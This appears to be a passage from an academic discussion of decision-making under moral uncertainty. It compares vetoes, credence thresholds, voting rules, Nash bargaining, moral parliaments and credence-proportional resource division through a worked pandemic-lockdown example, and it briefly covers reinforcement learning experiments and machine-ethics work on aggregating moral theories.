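One protection is to add up the credences of all the theories that count an option as catastrophic. The option is permissible if the total is below some limit *L*. If exactly one theory is right, the total is the probability that the right theory counts the option as catastrophic. In the lockdown case:

- No lockdown fails only the social justice test, so its total is 0.5.
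- Partial lockdown fails no test, so its total is 0.
- Full lockdown fails the utilitarian and libertarian tests, so its total is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

Only partial lockdown is permissible if the limit is 0.5 or lower, and all three policies are permissible if it is higher. The adviser's theory would raise partial lockdown's total to just 0.01.

When outcomes are uncertain, each theory adds to an option's total its credence multiplied by the probability that the option falls below the theory's threshold, *pᵢ* × *qᵢ(a)*. If a partial lockdown had a 10% chance of a social justice catastrophe and no chance of any other, its total would be 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A theory with credence 0.05 would add the same amount if the lockdown were certain to fall below its threshold.

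But the rule treats all catastrophes alike. No lockdown and full lockdown tie at 0.5, and they would still tie if full lockdown's libertarian score fell from 0 to −1,000. In effect, the rule scores every option 0 or 1 on each theory and permits any option whose expected score is high enough. At equal credence, crossing one theory's threshold therefore counts as much as crossing another's. This is a comparison between theories, although a much cruder one than MEC needs.

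### A credence floor

A credence floor applies to each theory separately, so objections from different theories are not added together. With a floor of 0.25, the utilitarian and social justice theories may veto but the libertarian theory may not. Partial lockdown is still the only permissible option, because the utilitarian theory's veto is enough to exclude full lockdown. With a floor of 0.35, only the social justice theory may veto, so partial and full lockdown are both permissible.

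If one theory that deems an option catastrophic has a credence at or above a given number, the total credence that the option is catastrophic must also be at or above that number. So a minimum credence for a theory to veto an option is never stricter than a limit on the total credence in catastrophe set at the same number, and it is sometimes more lenient.

| Number used as limit or floor | Permissible under a limit on the total | Permissible under a floor |
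| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | Partial | Partial |
| 0.35 | Partial | Partial, full |
| 0.5 | Partial | Partial, full |
| 0.6 | No, partial, full | No, partial, full |

A credence floor makes decisions easy to explain, because every veto comes from one theory with one set of reasons. But it also makes a theory's influence change abruptly at the floor. If the floor is 0.25, a theory with credence 0.26 can veto a national policy, while one with credence 0.24 can't veto any policy, however terrible the policy would be according to that theory.

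### The splitting problem

The more serious weakness of a floor is that its results depend on how the government counts theories. Suppose the floor is 0.25 and an official points out that utilitarianism comes in two versions, one based on happiness and the other on the satisfaction of people's preferences. Each version gets credence 0.15 and scores the three policies as utilitarianism did before. Neither can now veto full lockdown, so that policy becomes permissible. If the official also divides the social justice theory into three equal versions, no theory reaches the floor, and even having no lockdown is permissible, although the government still thinks there is a 50% chance that this would be a catastrophe.

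My Favourite Theory has the same problem, since it switched from full to partial lockdown when the social justice theory was divided. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) credits the objection to Toby Ord and calls this dependence on how we count theories "crazily arbitrary".

Gustafsson and Torpman, defending My Favourite Theory, answered with a rule that counts two theories as one if and only if the person is sure they will never face a choice on which the theories give different instructions. This removes the arbitrariness, since an official can no longer merge or divide theories at will. But it divides theories very finely, because almost any difference between two theories might one day affect a choice.

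In MacAskill's counterexample, Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit shared unequally and a slightly smaller one shared equally. She has credence 0.02 in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total, and 0.98 in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. She is unsure how much extra weight to give, so her credence in prioritarianism is split among 98 versions, with 0.01 in each. All 98 favour the equal distribution. Utilitarianism is still her favourite theory under the counting rule, so she must choose an option that she is 98% sure is wrong. Van de Poel gives a similar example with ten deontological theories, and takes Gustafsson and Torpman to accept such results unless someone finds a better way to count.

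The counting rule would be an even bigger problem for a credence floor than for My Favourite Theory, which still follows some theory, however small its credence. If the government divided its theories as finely as Tracy's are divided, none would reach a floor of 0.1, so no theory would have a veto.

A more promising idea is to count theories together when they agree about the decision. The two versions of utilitarianism both place full lockdown below their thresholds, so their credences would combine and restore the veto. But they might agree about full lockdown and disagree about another policy, so the government would have to regroup the theories for each option. If it groups all the theories that count an option as catastrophic, whatever their reasons, it is applying the limit on total credence. Dividing a theory can't change that total as long as its versions keep the same verdicts.

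For this reason, the limit on the total seems the better rule. The government can still explain its decision by naming the theories that contributed to the total, such as utilitarianism and libertarianism in the case of full lockdown. But it has to accept that several theories can jointly block an option for unrelated reasons, even though none is credible enough to block it alone.

### Rules without catastrophe thresholds

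Other rules avoid adding up different theories' scores and do not use a catastrophe threshold. They select the best option, or several tied for best, instead of a set of tolerable options. Van de Poel applies several of these rules to the lockdown case.

| Rule | No lockdown | Partial lockdown | Full lockdown | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely permissible | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | No or full lockdown |
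| Pairwise comparison | Loses to partial, ties with full | Beats no lockdown, ties with full | Ties with both | Partial lockdown |
| Borda count | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | Partial lockdown |
| Maximin | 10 | 5 | 0 | No lockdown |

Under **My Favourite Option**, people should choose the option they think is most likely to be right. In the top row, van de Poel assumes that the utilitarian theory permits everything except full lockdown, the social justice theory permits only full lockdown, and the libertarian theory permits only no lockdown. No lockdown and full lockdown then tie, each with a total credence of 0.5.

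The calculation is like the one for the limit on total credence, but the threshold for counting a theory against an option is different. The government's credence that partial lockdown is impermissible is 0.7, the highest of the three policies, while its credence that partial lockdown is catastrophic is 0. A policy that is somewhat wrong on most theories and disastrous on none does badly by the first measure and well by the second. Susan's split vial is an extreme case because she should choose it even though it is not the best option on either of her theories.

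The rule can also work by comparing options in pairs. Partial lockdown beats no lockdown by 0.8 to 0.2 and ties with full lockdown, so it never loses. But sometimes every option loses to another. MacAskill imagines Ursula, who has almost equal credence in three theories, with these rankings from best to worst:

- theory 1 (credence 0.33): A, A′, B, C
- theory 2 (credence 0.33): B, C, A, A′
- theory 3 (credence 0.34): C, A, A′, B

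Ursula starts with A. She accepts an offer to swap it for C, because theories 2 and 3 prefer C to A. She then swaps C for B, which theories 1 and 2 prefer, and B for A′, which theories 1 and 3 prefer. She ends up with A′, although all three theories rank it below A. She might avoid this by looking ahead, but MacAskill shows that if someone keeps repeating the offers, even a person who foresees every trade can end up with A′.

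Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that My Favourite Theory can also go wrong over a series of choices. A veto with absolute thresholds can't produce Ursula's cycle, because whether an option passes doesn't depend on the alternatives.

**The Borda count** uses each theory's whole ranking. MacAskill defends it for theories that only rank options, using the example of Julia, a judge who is very confident that a defendant is innocent. A crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. A retrial would also end in acquittal, but later, when a riot is much less likely. Julia's theories rank her options as follows:

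- utilitarian (credence 0.35): convict, retrial, acquit
- common sense (credence 0.34): retrial, acquit, convict
- deontological (credence 0.31): acquit, retrial, convict

Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she should convict, because convicting has the highest credence of being best. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, the Borda scores are 1.70 for convicting, 2.34 for a retrial and 1.96 for acquitting. A retrial is surely the right choice. The exclusion procedure would probably also rule out convicting, because convicting an innocent man is the kind of act that would be catastrophic according to the common-sense and deontological theories.

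Dividing an option into several versions can change which option wins the Borda count, although dividing a theory doesn't. In another of MacAskill's cases, Sophie can let a runaway train kill five people, flick a switch so that it kills one person instead, or push a large man in front of it. Given her credences, flicking the switch wins. But if she can flick the switch left or right with the same result, and counts these as two options, doing nothing wins. MacAskill proposes giving each option a size and dividing that size between its versions. This works for the switch, but he leaves open how to measure an option's size and relies on intuition.

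An option's Borda score also depends on which other options are available. When "no lockdown" is on the list, partial lockdown beats full lockdown by 2.3 to 2.0. If the government removes "no lockdown", which nobody was going to choose, partial and full lockdown tie at 1.5 each.

In elections, this dependence encourages people to misreport their preferences. MacAskill thinks it matters less here, because theories aren't agents and can't misreport their rankings. This is a good answer for one person thinking alone, but a weaker one for a government that takes its rankings from advisers who each support a theory.

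**Maximin**, which selects the option with the highest minimum score, chooses no lockdown, but only because it compares levels across theories. Adding 20 to every libertarian score changes neither the libertarian theory nor MEC's choice. But the lowest scores become 10 for no lockdown and 20 for each of the other options, so maximin then rejects no lockdown.

Maximin also ignores credences. On the original scores, the libertarian theory determines the result with a credence of 0.2, and would do so even at 0.001. Without that theory, partial and full lockdown would tie at 20 and no lockdown would come last with 10. A veto under unanimity also ignores credences, but a floor or a limit can correct this. With maximin, the government would have to exclude improbable theories beforehand.

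### Evaluating sets of options

All these rules judge options individually. Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and permissibility*, argue that this is a mistake, because the range of choices that morality leaves open matters in some theories.

Their example is Sue, who has a good standard of living and has just received $30,000. She is 99% sure she may do as she likes with it. She gives 1% credence to Peter Singer's view that people like her must give away what they would otherwise spend on luxuries. On their reading, this view requires her to donate the full amount. She thinks keeping the money would be only a minor wrong even if Singer is right. Giving it all away is the only option that both views permit, so a rule that puts options certain to be permissible first requires her to do so.

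Barry and Tomlin find this far too demanding. The view that Sue finds most credible has no objection to her giving away $30,000, but it does object to a morality that requires her to. Their proposal is to score every possible set of options and make everything in the winning set permissible. The method has these steps:

1. For each theory, score each option 0 if it is permissible and below 0 if it is wrong, with lower scores for worse wrongs. Take the average of the scores in the set.
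2. Add that theory's score for the set as a whole, with 0 for the theory's preferred set and negative scores for sets that it considers too restrictive.
3. Multiply the result by the credence in the theory, and add up the results for all theories.

Suppose there are three options, A, B and C. Under Theory 1, which has credence 0.4, only the options themselves matter, and their scores are 0, −1 and −20. Under Theory 2, which has credence 0.6, all three are permissible and having a choice is valuable. The table compares three of the seven possible sets.

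| Set | Theory 1: average of options | Theory 2: score for the set | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | −10 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−10) = −6 |
| A, B | −0.5 | −2 | 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × (−2) = −1.4 |
| A, B, C | −7 | 0 | 0.4 × (−7) + 0.6 × 0 = −2.8 |

The set containing A and B wins, so Sue may risk the minor wrong but not the serious one. For the $30,000, Barry and Tomlin think the method would leave her a range of permissible donations but would not let her keep everything. The exclusion procedure would let her keep it all, because keeping the money isn't catastrophic on either view and a credence of 0.01 is below any ordinary floor.

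Unlike vetoes, the proposal accounts for how much choice the government has left. If the theories veto every policy except one, then under each theory that policy may be tolerable but the lack of choice still objectionable. However, the scoring requires more intertheoretic comparison than MEC does. The government would have to compare wrongs across theories, restrictions on choice across theories, and ideally wrongs with restrictions. Barry and Tomlin admit that they don't know whether this is possible.

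They also describe a puzzle about ties. Suppose the sets {D, E} and {D, F} tie for the highest score, while {D, E, F} scores lower. Someone who may pick either winning set can end up doing D, E or F, so in practice they have the same options as under {D, E, F}.

Averaging also creates a problem for anyone worried about catastrophe, because a serious wrong can become permissible when there are many harmless alternatives. Suppose a set contains C, which theory 1 scores at −20, and 39 harmless options, which it scores at 0. The average is only −0.5, so including C lowers the set's overall score by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If theory 2 would deduct one point for leaving C out, excluding C lowers the overall score by 0.6, so C becomes permissible. A government could prevent this by applying its vetoes first and using Barry and Tomlin's method only on the options that remain.

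### Voting among theories in machine learning

Researchers have also tested voting rules in software. In 2020, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman ran experiments in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. They gave the system a separate reward for each moral theory and had the theories vote on its actions (*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, 2021).

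The system moved around a small grid where a runaway trolley was heading for X people. The system could do nothing, or stand on a switch that sent the trolley towards one bystander. The utilitarian reward counted all harm, while the deontological reward counted only harm that the system caused. The researchers compared two voting rules while varying X and the credences.

In **Nash voting**, each theory has the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and the system multiplies those votes by the credence in that theory. The researchers trained the theories as competing players, each to get the best result by its own standard. The rule resembles bargaining in this respect, but without negotiation.

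In **variance voting**, the system rescales each theory's scores so that they have the same average spread across the situations the system meets, then adds them up, weighted by credence. This method involves no strategic voting. MacAskill had defended it for single decisions in which each theory's scores measure the gaps between options but the theories have no common scale.

Nash voting had two faults:

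- **It could ignore the stakes.** In a single trolley problem, the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. Neither theory had a reason to save votes, so each spent its whole budget. When the system faced two trolley problems in a row with one budget, and didn't know the second value of X in advance, the stakes began to matter.
- **It rarely compromised.** In another version, the system could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people or do nothing. Their utilitarian scores were −1, −2 and −X, and their deontological scores were −4, −1 and 0. Diverting the trolley is a natural compromise when X is large, but apart from minor artefacts Nash voting never chose it.

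Variance voting responded to the stakes and chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close. Its flaw appeared when the researchers added a "doomsday" action, which scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The system never chose this action, but in many situations adding it changed the choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The action increased the spread of the utilitarian scores more than the spread of the deontological scores, so rescaling shrank the utilitarian objection to letting X people come to harm. Nash voting did not have this problem.

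With a catastrophe threshold, the system could veto the doomsday action before rescaling the scores, which would keep the action from distorting the vote. This wouldn't help when the distorting option was bad but not catastrophic, and Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious general solution.

Variance voting also shows that a vote can give a very different result from a veto. If we rescale the three lockdown theories to the same spread within this one decision, the weighted totals are about −0.29 for no lockdown, 0.08 for partial lockdown and 0.21 for full lockdown. The vote selects full lockdown, even though it falls below the thresholds of two of the three theories.

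Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments used two simple theories with scores they had chosen, so the results are better evidence about the voting rules than about how a capable AI system would behave. They didn't name a best method. They suspected that every method has serious faults, because of impossibility results in voting theory, and that the best choice depends on the setting.

Baum and Slavkovik's *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025) later examined where such rules belong in a system's reasoning. In its formal model, a system evaluates its options, determines which are permissible, and then chooses among those. This structure is similar to that of the exclusion procedure, and it separates the question of who may veto from that of how to choose the final option.

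One example is a content moderation system that has to decide whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. Censoring it protects a naked child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and keeps a public-domain image available, but fails to protect the child's dignity. If an option needs at least two considerations in its favour, leaving the photograph up is the only permissible option. If any consideration against an option can veto it, there may be no permissible option.

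Baum and Slavkovik conclude that choosing such a rule is itself a moral decision, and that developers can't avoid it by having a system learn from many people's preferences. Someone still has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them. They add that a person's role can justify a veto, as when a hospital lets a doctor block a triage system's recommendation. Such a veto doesn't depend on how much credence anyone has in the doctor's moral theory.

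## Forming the permissible set by bargaining from the default

A veto can block an option but gives nobody a reason to look for one that suits every theory better. Some philosophers therefore treat moral uncertainty as a negotiation. They imagine a representative for each theory, and the representatives look for an agreement that each prefers to the disagreement point, which is the outcome if they fail to agree. If the government uses its default action as that point, the default affects every decision, not only those in which no other option passes.

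### The bargaining model

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, adapt a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for bargaining between people. Let *dᵢ* be theory *i*'s score at the disagreement point. The model then works in two steps:

1. Discard every option that scores below *dᵢ* on any theory, because that theory's representative would do better by refusing to agree.
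2. From the remaining options, choose the one with the highest Nash product, *N(a)* = (*c₁(a)* − *d₁*)^*p₁* × (*c₂(a)* − *d₂*)^*p₂* × … × (*cₙ(a)* − *dₙ*)^*pₙ*.

Each bracket is one theory's gain from the agreement over having no agreement. The exponent is the credence in that theory, so a more credible theory has more influence. This version is called asymmetric because Nash's original has no exponents and treats the parties equally. The formula multiplies the gains, so an option that gives at least one theory no gain has a product of zero.

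Susan's vial shows how this favours compromise. Suppose a patient who gets none of the drug has a welfare of 0. If a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully, giving the whole vial to Anne scores 50, giving it to Charlotte scores 100, and splitting it scores 98. If it doesn't count, the scores are 50, 0 and 49. If the disagreement point is the lowest score on each view, 50 on the first and 0 on the second, giving the whole vial to Anne gains nothing on the first view, and giving it to Charlotte gains nothing on the second. Splitting it gains 48 on the first and 49 on the second, so the model selects it.

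The model needs no exchange rate between theories. Multiplying the libertarian scores by 1.5, both for the options and at the disagreement point, multiplies every product by 1.5^0.2, or about 1.08, so the order of the products stays the same. Dividing a theory into identical versions also makes no difference, since *x*^0.15 × *x*^0.15 = *x*^0.3, whereas it can change the result under a credence floor.

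However, the model can only include theories that evaluate a gamble by its expected score. This excludes theories that only rank options and those that treat risk in some other way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this "a little awkward" and don't know how to avoid it.

### Candidates for the disagreement point

When people bargain, the disagreement point is whatever would happen if the talks failed. Moral theories don't hold talks, so there is no such fact to discover. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think we should simply pick a point that makes the model give good answers, and they suggest several:

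- the result of doing nothing, or of doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds;
- the lowest available score on each theory, which they call the anti-utopia point and which may not match any real option;
- a lottery over the theories' favourite options, in which each favourite's chance of selection equals the credence in its theory.

The choice makes an enormous difference in the lockdown case. The table lists scores in the order utilitarian, social justice, libertarian.

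| Disagreement point | Scores at that point | Policies at least as good on every theory | Policy or lottery selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lockdown | 30, 10, 60 | No lockdown | No lockdown |
| Partial lockdown | 50, 20, 5 | Partial lockdown | Partial lockdown |
| Full lockdown | 20, 50, 0 | Full lockdown | Full lockdown |
| Lowest score on each theory | 20, 10, 0 | All three | Partial lockdown, or a lottery if the model allows one |
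| Lottery over favourites | 31, 33, 13.5 | None | The same lottery |

If the government would do nothing without an agreement, the libertarian representative already has a score of 60, the highest available. Even a lottery with a 1% chance of a partial lockdown would reduce the expected score to 59.45. The libertarian therefore refuses every proposal, and the government does nothing.

The same thing happens if the default is either of the other two policies, because some theory ranks each policy highest and that theory's representative has no reason to leave it. Credences don't change this, since they enter only at the second step. The libertarian representative would block any change at a credence of 0.001, just as at 0.2. This seems a very poor way for a government to respond to a pandemic.

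Starting from the lowest scores gives the representatives something to negotiate about. The no-lockdown and full-lockdown policies both have a product of zero, because the social justice theory gains nothing from the first and the other two theories gain nothing from the second. Partial lockdown wins because its gains of 30, 10 and 5 give the highest product, 30^0.3 × 10^0.5 × 5^0.2, or about 12.1.

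This point has its own weakness, because a terrible option can move it. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah awards grants and is unsure whether animals matter morally. His first three applications are for cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, and eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals. They score 10, 20 and 15 if all sentient animals count, and 10, 0 and 9 if only humans do. If he gives the two views equal credence, eradicating the disease wins, with gains of 5 and 9 over the lowest scores.

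A fourth applicant proposes injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals, which scores −50 on the first view and 0 on the second. Abdullah would never fund this, but it lowers the first view's disagreement score from 10 to −50. The cash transfers now gain 60 and 10, against 65 and 9 for eradicating the disease. Since 60 × 10 = 600 and 65 × 9 = 585, the cash transfers win. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest preventing this by ignoring any option that another option beats on at least one theory and at least matches on the rest.

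### Why the model allows lotteries

Nash's theory assumes that the parties can choose any point between two possible agreements. Policies are usually separate options, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt allow lotteries over them to provide the points in between. A fifty-fifty lottery between two policies gives each moral theory an expected score halfway between its scores for those policies.

Suppose the government starts from the lowest scores and considers a lottery with a 10% chance of no lockdown, a 50% chance of a partial lockdown and a 40% chance of a full one.

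| Theory | Expected score | Gain over the lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | 0.1 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 36 | 16 |
| Social justice | 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 31 | 21 |
| Libertarian | 0.1 × 60 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 8.5 | 8.5 |

The product is 16^0.3 × 21^0.5 × 8.5^0.2, or about 16.2, which is higher than partial lockdown's 12.1. The best lottery has chances of roughly 23%, 36% and 41%, and a product of about 16.8.

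With only two options, and the lowest scores as the disagreement point, the solution is a lottery whenever the theories disagree. If *x* is the chance of the option ranked higher by the first theory, the product is proportional to *x*^*p₁* × (1 − *x*)^*p₂*, which is highest when *x* equals *p₁*. So Bob, who has credence 0.1 in the view that teaching Sue to drive is gravely wrong, should give himself a 10% chance of breaking his promise. The chance would still be 10% if the lesson were only slightly wrong on that view.

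With a third option, the stakes can affect the outcome. Suppose two theories each give a score of 1 to their own favourite option, 0 to the other's favourite, and 0.7 to a compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the compromise beats every lottery if the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

### Tolerable options and improvements on the default

A catastrophe threshold keeps any option that is tolerable on every theory, whereas the first step of the bargaining model keeps only options that are at least as good as the disagreement point on every theory. If the disagreement point is the default, this step is the same as a default-relative threshold with a tolerated shortfall of zero. It therefore rules out options for tiny losses, such as a policy that would save thousands of lives but lower the libertarian score from 60 to 59.

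Bargaining can also be far too lenient. When the disagreement point is the lowest score on each theory, all three lockdown policies pass the first step, including the two that the thresholds of 25, 15 and 3 rule out. An agreement only has to improve on the disagreement point, so if that point is disastrous, a policy that is only slightly less disastrous can pass.

Lotteries make this worse. The 10/50/40 lottery has expected scores of 36, 31 and 8.5, all comfortably above the thresholds. But it carries a 10% chance of a social justice catastrophe and a 40% chance of a policy that is catastrophic on both other theories, so it would fail any sensible risk limit.

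The government can combine the two methods by using the thresholds as the disagreement point, which needn't correspond to a real option. Partial lockdown is then the only policy at least as good as that point on every theory, as it is under unanimous vetoes. The government would still have to apply its risk limits separately to exclude lotteries like the one above.

### Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's verdict

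In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that their approach is worse than at least one version of MEC, the one that first rescales the theories' scores to the same spread.

One is the model's attitude to risk. Choosing the highest Nash product is equivalent to choosing the highest credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains:

*p₁* log(*c₁(a)* − *d₁*) + … + *pₙ* log(*cₙ(a)* − *dₙ*)

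A logarithm rises more and more slowly as the gain grows, so the model ranks a moderate gain on every theory above a huge gain on just one. This builds in caution about which theory is right, but not about what will actually happen, because the gains are expected gains.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of James, who can't decide whether to give his charity budget to fighting poverty or to animal welfare. Suppose he has equal credence in two theories, one favouring each cause, and each theory's score rises in proportion to the money its cause receives. If bargaining starts from the lowest scores, an equal split gets the model's highest rating, but so does tossing a coin and giving everything to the winning cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be as happy with the coin. The fault matters even more for anyone trying to avoid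 catastrophes, because the model can rate a gamble that could end in triumph or disaster by every theory's standards as highly as a safe compromise.

Their other reason is that the answer depends on how we divide up decisions, which they call the problem of small worlds. For example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory.

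| Combination | Utilitarian | Common sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers both choices together, the model selects the second row, which is nearly the best on both theories. If she considers them separately, she should toss a coin for each. Each of the four combinations then has a 25% chance, and the expected score is 0 on both theories instead of 9. MEC gives the same answer either way if every theory treats the two issues as separable.

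The most plausible reason to prefer bargaining is that it resists fanaticism, but it doesn't do so completely. Suppose option A scores 10 on a theory with credence 0.99 and 0 on a theory with credence 0.01, while option B scores 0 and 10. Suppose also that the disagreement point is −10,000 on the first theory and −1 on the second. Moving from A to B reduces the first theory's gain only slightly, from 10,010 to 10,000, but raises the second theory's gain from 1 to 11. The model therefore selects B, the option favoured by the theory with credence 0.01. A default that is disastrous on the most credible theory thus deprives that theory of its bargaining power.

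Greaves and Cotton-Barratt later softened their conclusion. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question whether bargaining or the rescaled version of MEC is better.

### The moral parliament

The idea of negotiation between moral theories is older than this model. In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Nick Bostrom (2009) described a parliament that he had been developing with Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, the delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom offered this as a metaphor that seemed roughly right.

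Under ordinary majority rule, a theory with 51 of 100 delegates could ignore the other 49. Bostrom proposes having the delegates believe that each option's chance of selection equals its share of the votes. Ten delegates then seem to have a 10% chance of getting their way. They can't block anything, but the majority has a reason to offer them concessions for giving up that chance. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so an option with little support is never chosen by chance.

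Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the proposal and apply it to Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, which favours the pie; 30% in a view that counts pigs but not clams, which favours the linguine; 10% in a view that counts both, which favours the curry; and 20% in a view that forbids pork. My Favourite Theory selects the pie, and My Favourite Option selects the linguine. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, because none would strongly object to it. They admit that this is an informal judgement, since the example doesn't specify how much is at stake under each view.

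The lockdown case is less encouraging. Of the 100 delegates, 50 represent the social justice theory, 30 the utilitarian theory and 20 the libertarian theory. If nobody makes a deal, the delegates expect a lottery over their favourites, and no policy or other lottery would be better than this one for all three groups. No two groups can gain from a private deal either. So each group votes for its favourite, and full lockdown wins with 50 votes, even though it scores lowest on both of the other theories.

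The delegates' false belief, which is meant to protect minorities, contributes to this result by leading the libertarians to waste their votes. They vote for no lockdown because they think they have a 20% chance of getting it. If they knew that the most popular option would win, they would do better to join the utilitarians in voting for a partial lockdown, which would tie the vote at 50 each.

A minority gets better protection when the parliament considers several issues at once. Libertarian delegates could trade their votes on questions they care less about, such as school funding, for votes against a full lockdown. Bostrom gives the example of someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism, who might live selfishly but give part of their income to research on existential risks.

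This raises Jenny's problem again. A parliament that takes decisions one at a time can miss trades that are better according to every theory, but nobody can work out what it would decide if it took all of a person's decisions together. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to choose how many decisions to group together, and accept that the parliament's preferences can be cyclic, as they can under majority voting without bargaining.

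### Dividing resources by credence

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant choose a disagreement point that the earlier model lacks. They give each theory's representative a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the credence in that theory. Without a deal, each representative spends that share as the theory recommends. Plant explored a similar division in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022). The 2025 paper calls its version the Moral Marketplace Theory because the representatives own and trade property.

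The bargaining theory's answer is simplest when the representatives have nothing to trade. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and 40% in one that favours local soup kitchens. Under the bargaining theory, she gives 60% of her money to deworming and 40% to the kitchens. If a dollar to each moral theory's own cause is worth five to the other by that theory's scale, and the two scales are comparable, then under MEC she gives everything to deworming.

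The proportional split can be wasteful, and bargaining corrects this. In another case, Jane is equally divided between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. She could fund fertility treatment, contraception or bed nets against malaria. Let *f*, *k* and *m* be the fractions of her money that go to each, and suppose the scores are:

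- total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*k* + 3*m*
- anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*k* + 3*m*

If each representative spends half of the money on its favourite cause, the effects cancel out and both scores are 0. If they agree to put everything into bed nets, both scores are 3. This is the best they can do because the two scores always add up to 6*m*, so their product can't exceed 9. The bargain uses Nash's formula without exponents because the credences have already determined each representative's share of the money.

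The theory is also undemanding when the agent has little credence in a demanding view. Barry and Tomlin's Sue, who has 1% credence in Singer's view, could satisfy the theory by donating $300 of her $30,000. The representative of common-sense morality has no objection to her giving away the rest, but no reason to agree to it either.

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops a related theory in more detail and explains why the disagreement point matters even for charitable giving. Suppose one theory, with credence 0.6, favours global health and is risk-averse, so its score rises with the square root of the money spent on health. The other, with credence 0.4, favours future generations and is risk-neutral. If the disagreement point is a lottery over the theories' favourite options, the health theory's representative will accept a smaller share to avoid the chance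 of getting nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model then gives health only about half of the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get a smaller share because it is risk-averse.

Lloyd also replaces the Nash product with a rule that doesn't depend on expected scores, and so can include theories that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to leave out. Lloyd first lists the outcomes that are at least as good as the disagreement point on every theory and that can't be replaced by an outcome that is better on one theory and no worse on the others. Each outcome then gets a fraction for each theory, which is the share of the list that it equals or beats on that theory. The rule selects the outcome whose lowest fraction is highest. Suppose three theories rank the listed outcomes X-Y-Z, Z-Y-X and Y-X-Z, from best to worst. Y's lowest fraction is two thirds, while X's and Z's are one third,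 so the rule selects Y.

Lloyd's representatives can also make contracts about later decisions. In Lloyd's example, two theories have equal credence, and the decision-maker receives 100 units of money now and 100 later. The first theory cares most about something available only now, and the second about something available only later. If both representatives always spend their own shares, each theory scores 750. If they agree that the first will control all the money now and the second all of it later, each theory scores 1,100. Such contracts let a minority theory concentrate its influence on the decisions that matter most to it, as the parliament was meant to do.

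### Choices that can't be divided

A government can divide a budget in proportion to its credences, but it can't impose 50% of a full lockdown, 30% of a partial one and 20% of none. Setting different rules in different regions wouldn't achieve this either, because people would carry the virus between them, and the result might be bad on every theory.

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a similar problem. A flood threatens giraffes in one mine shaft and canaries in another, and someone gives equal credence to a theory on which canaries count as much as giraffes and one on which they count a quarter as much. Splitting the available bricks evenly between the shafts would send debris into both and kill every animal.

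For such cases, they and Lloyd replace shares of a resource with lottery tickets. Each theory's representative gets a chance of making the decision equal to the credence in that theory, and the representatives can make contracts before the draw. In the mine, blocking the canaries' shaft scores 20 on the first theory and 5 on the second, while blocking the giraffes' shaft scores 10 on both. With equal credences, the lottery has expected scores of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft saves some animals in each and scores 16 and 8, so both representatives agree to it without a draw.

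The method is harder to defend when no such compromise exists. Suppose the only way to stop a trolley from killing two strangers is to push George in front of it, and the decision-maker has 10% credence in a theory that requires this and 90% in one that forbids it. The representatives have nothing to offer each other, so the choice goes to a lottery in which George has a 10% chance of dying. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that one of them finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to imagine the lottery and choose the option most likely to win, which spares George.

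In the lockdown case, the tickets produce the lottery over favourites. No deal improves on this lottery, so the government must either hold the draw or choose its most likely result, full lockdown. My Favourite Theory also selects full lockdown, which gives the utilitarian and libertarian theories their lowest scores. A partial lockdown is the only policy that passes all three illustrative thresholds, but it never gets more than a 30% chance.

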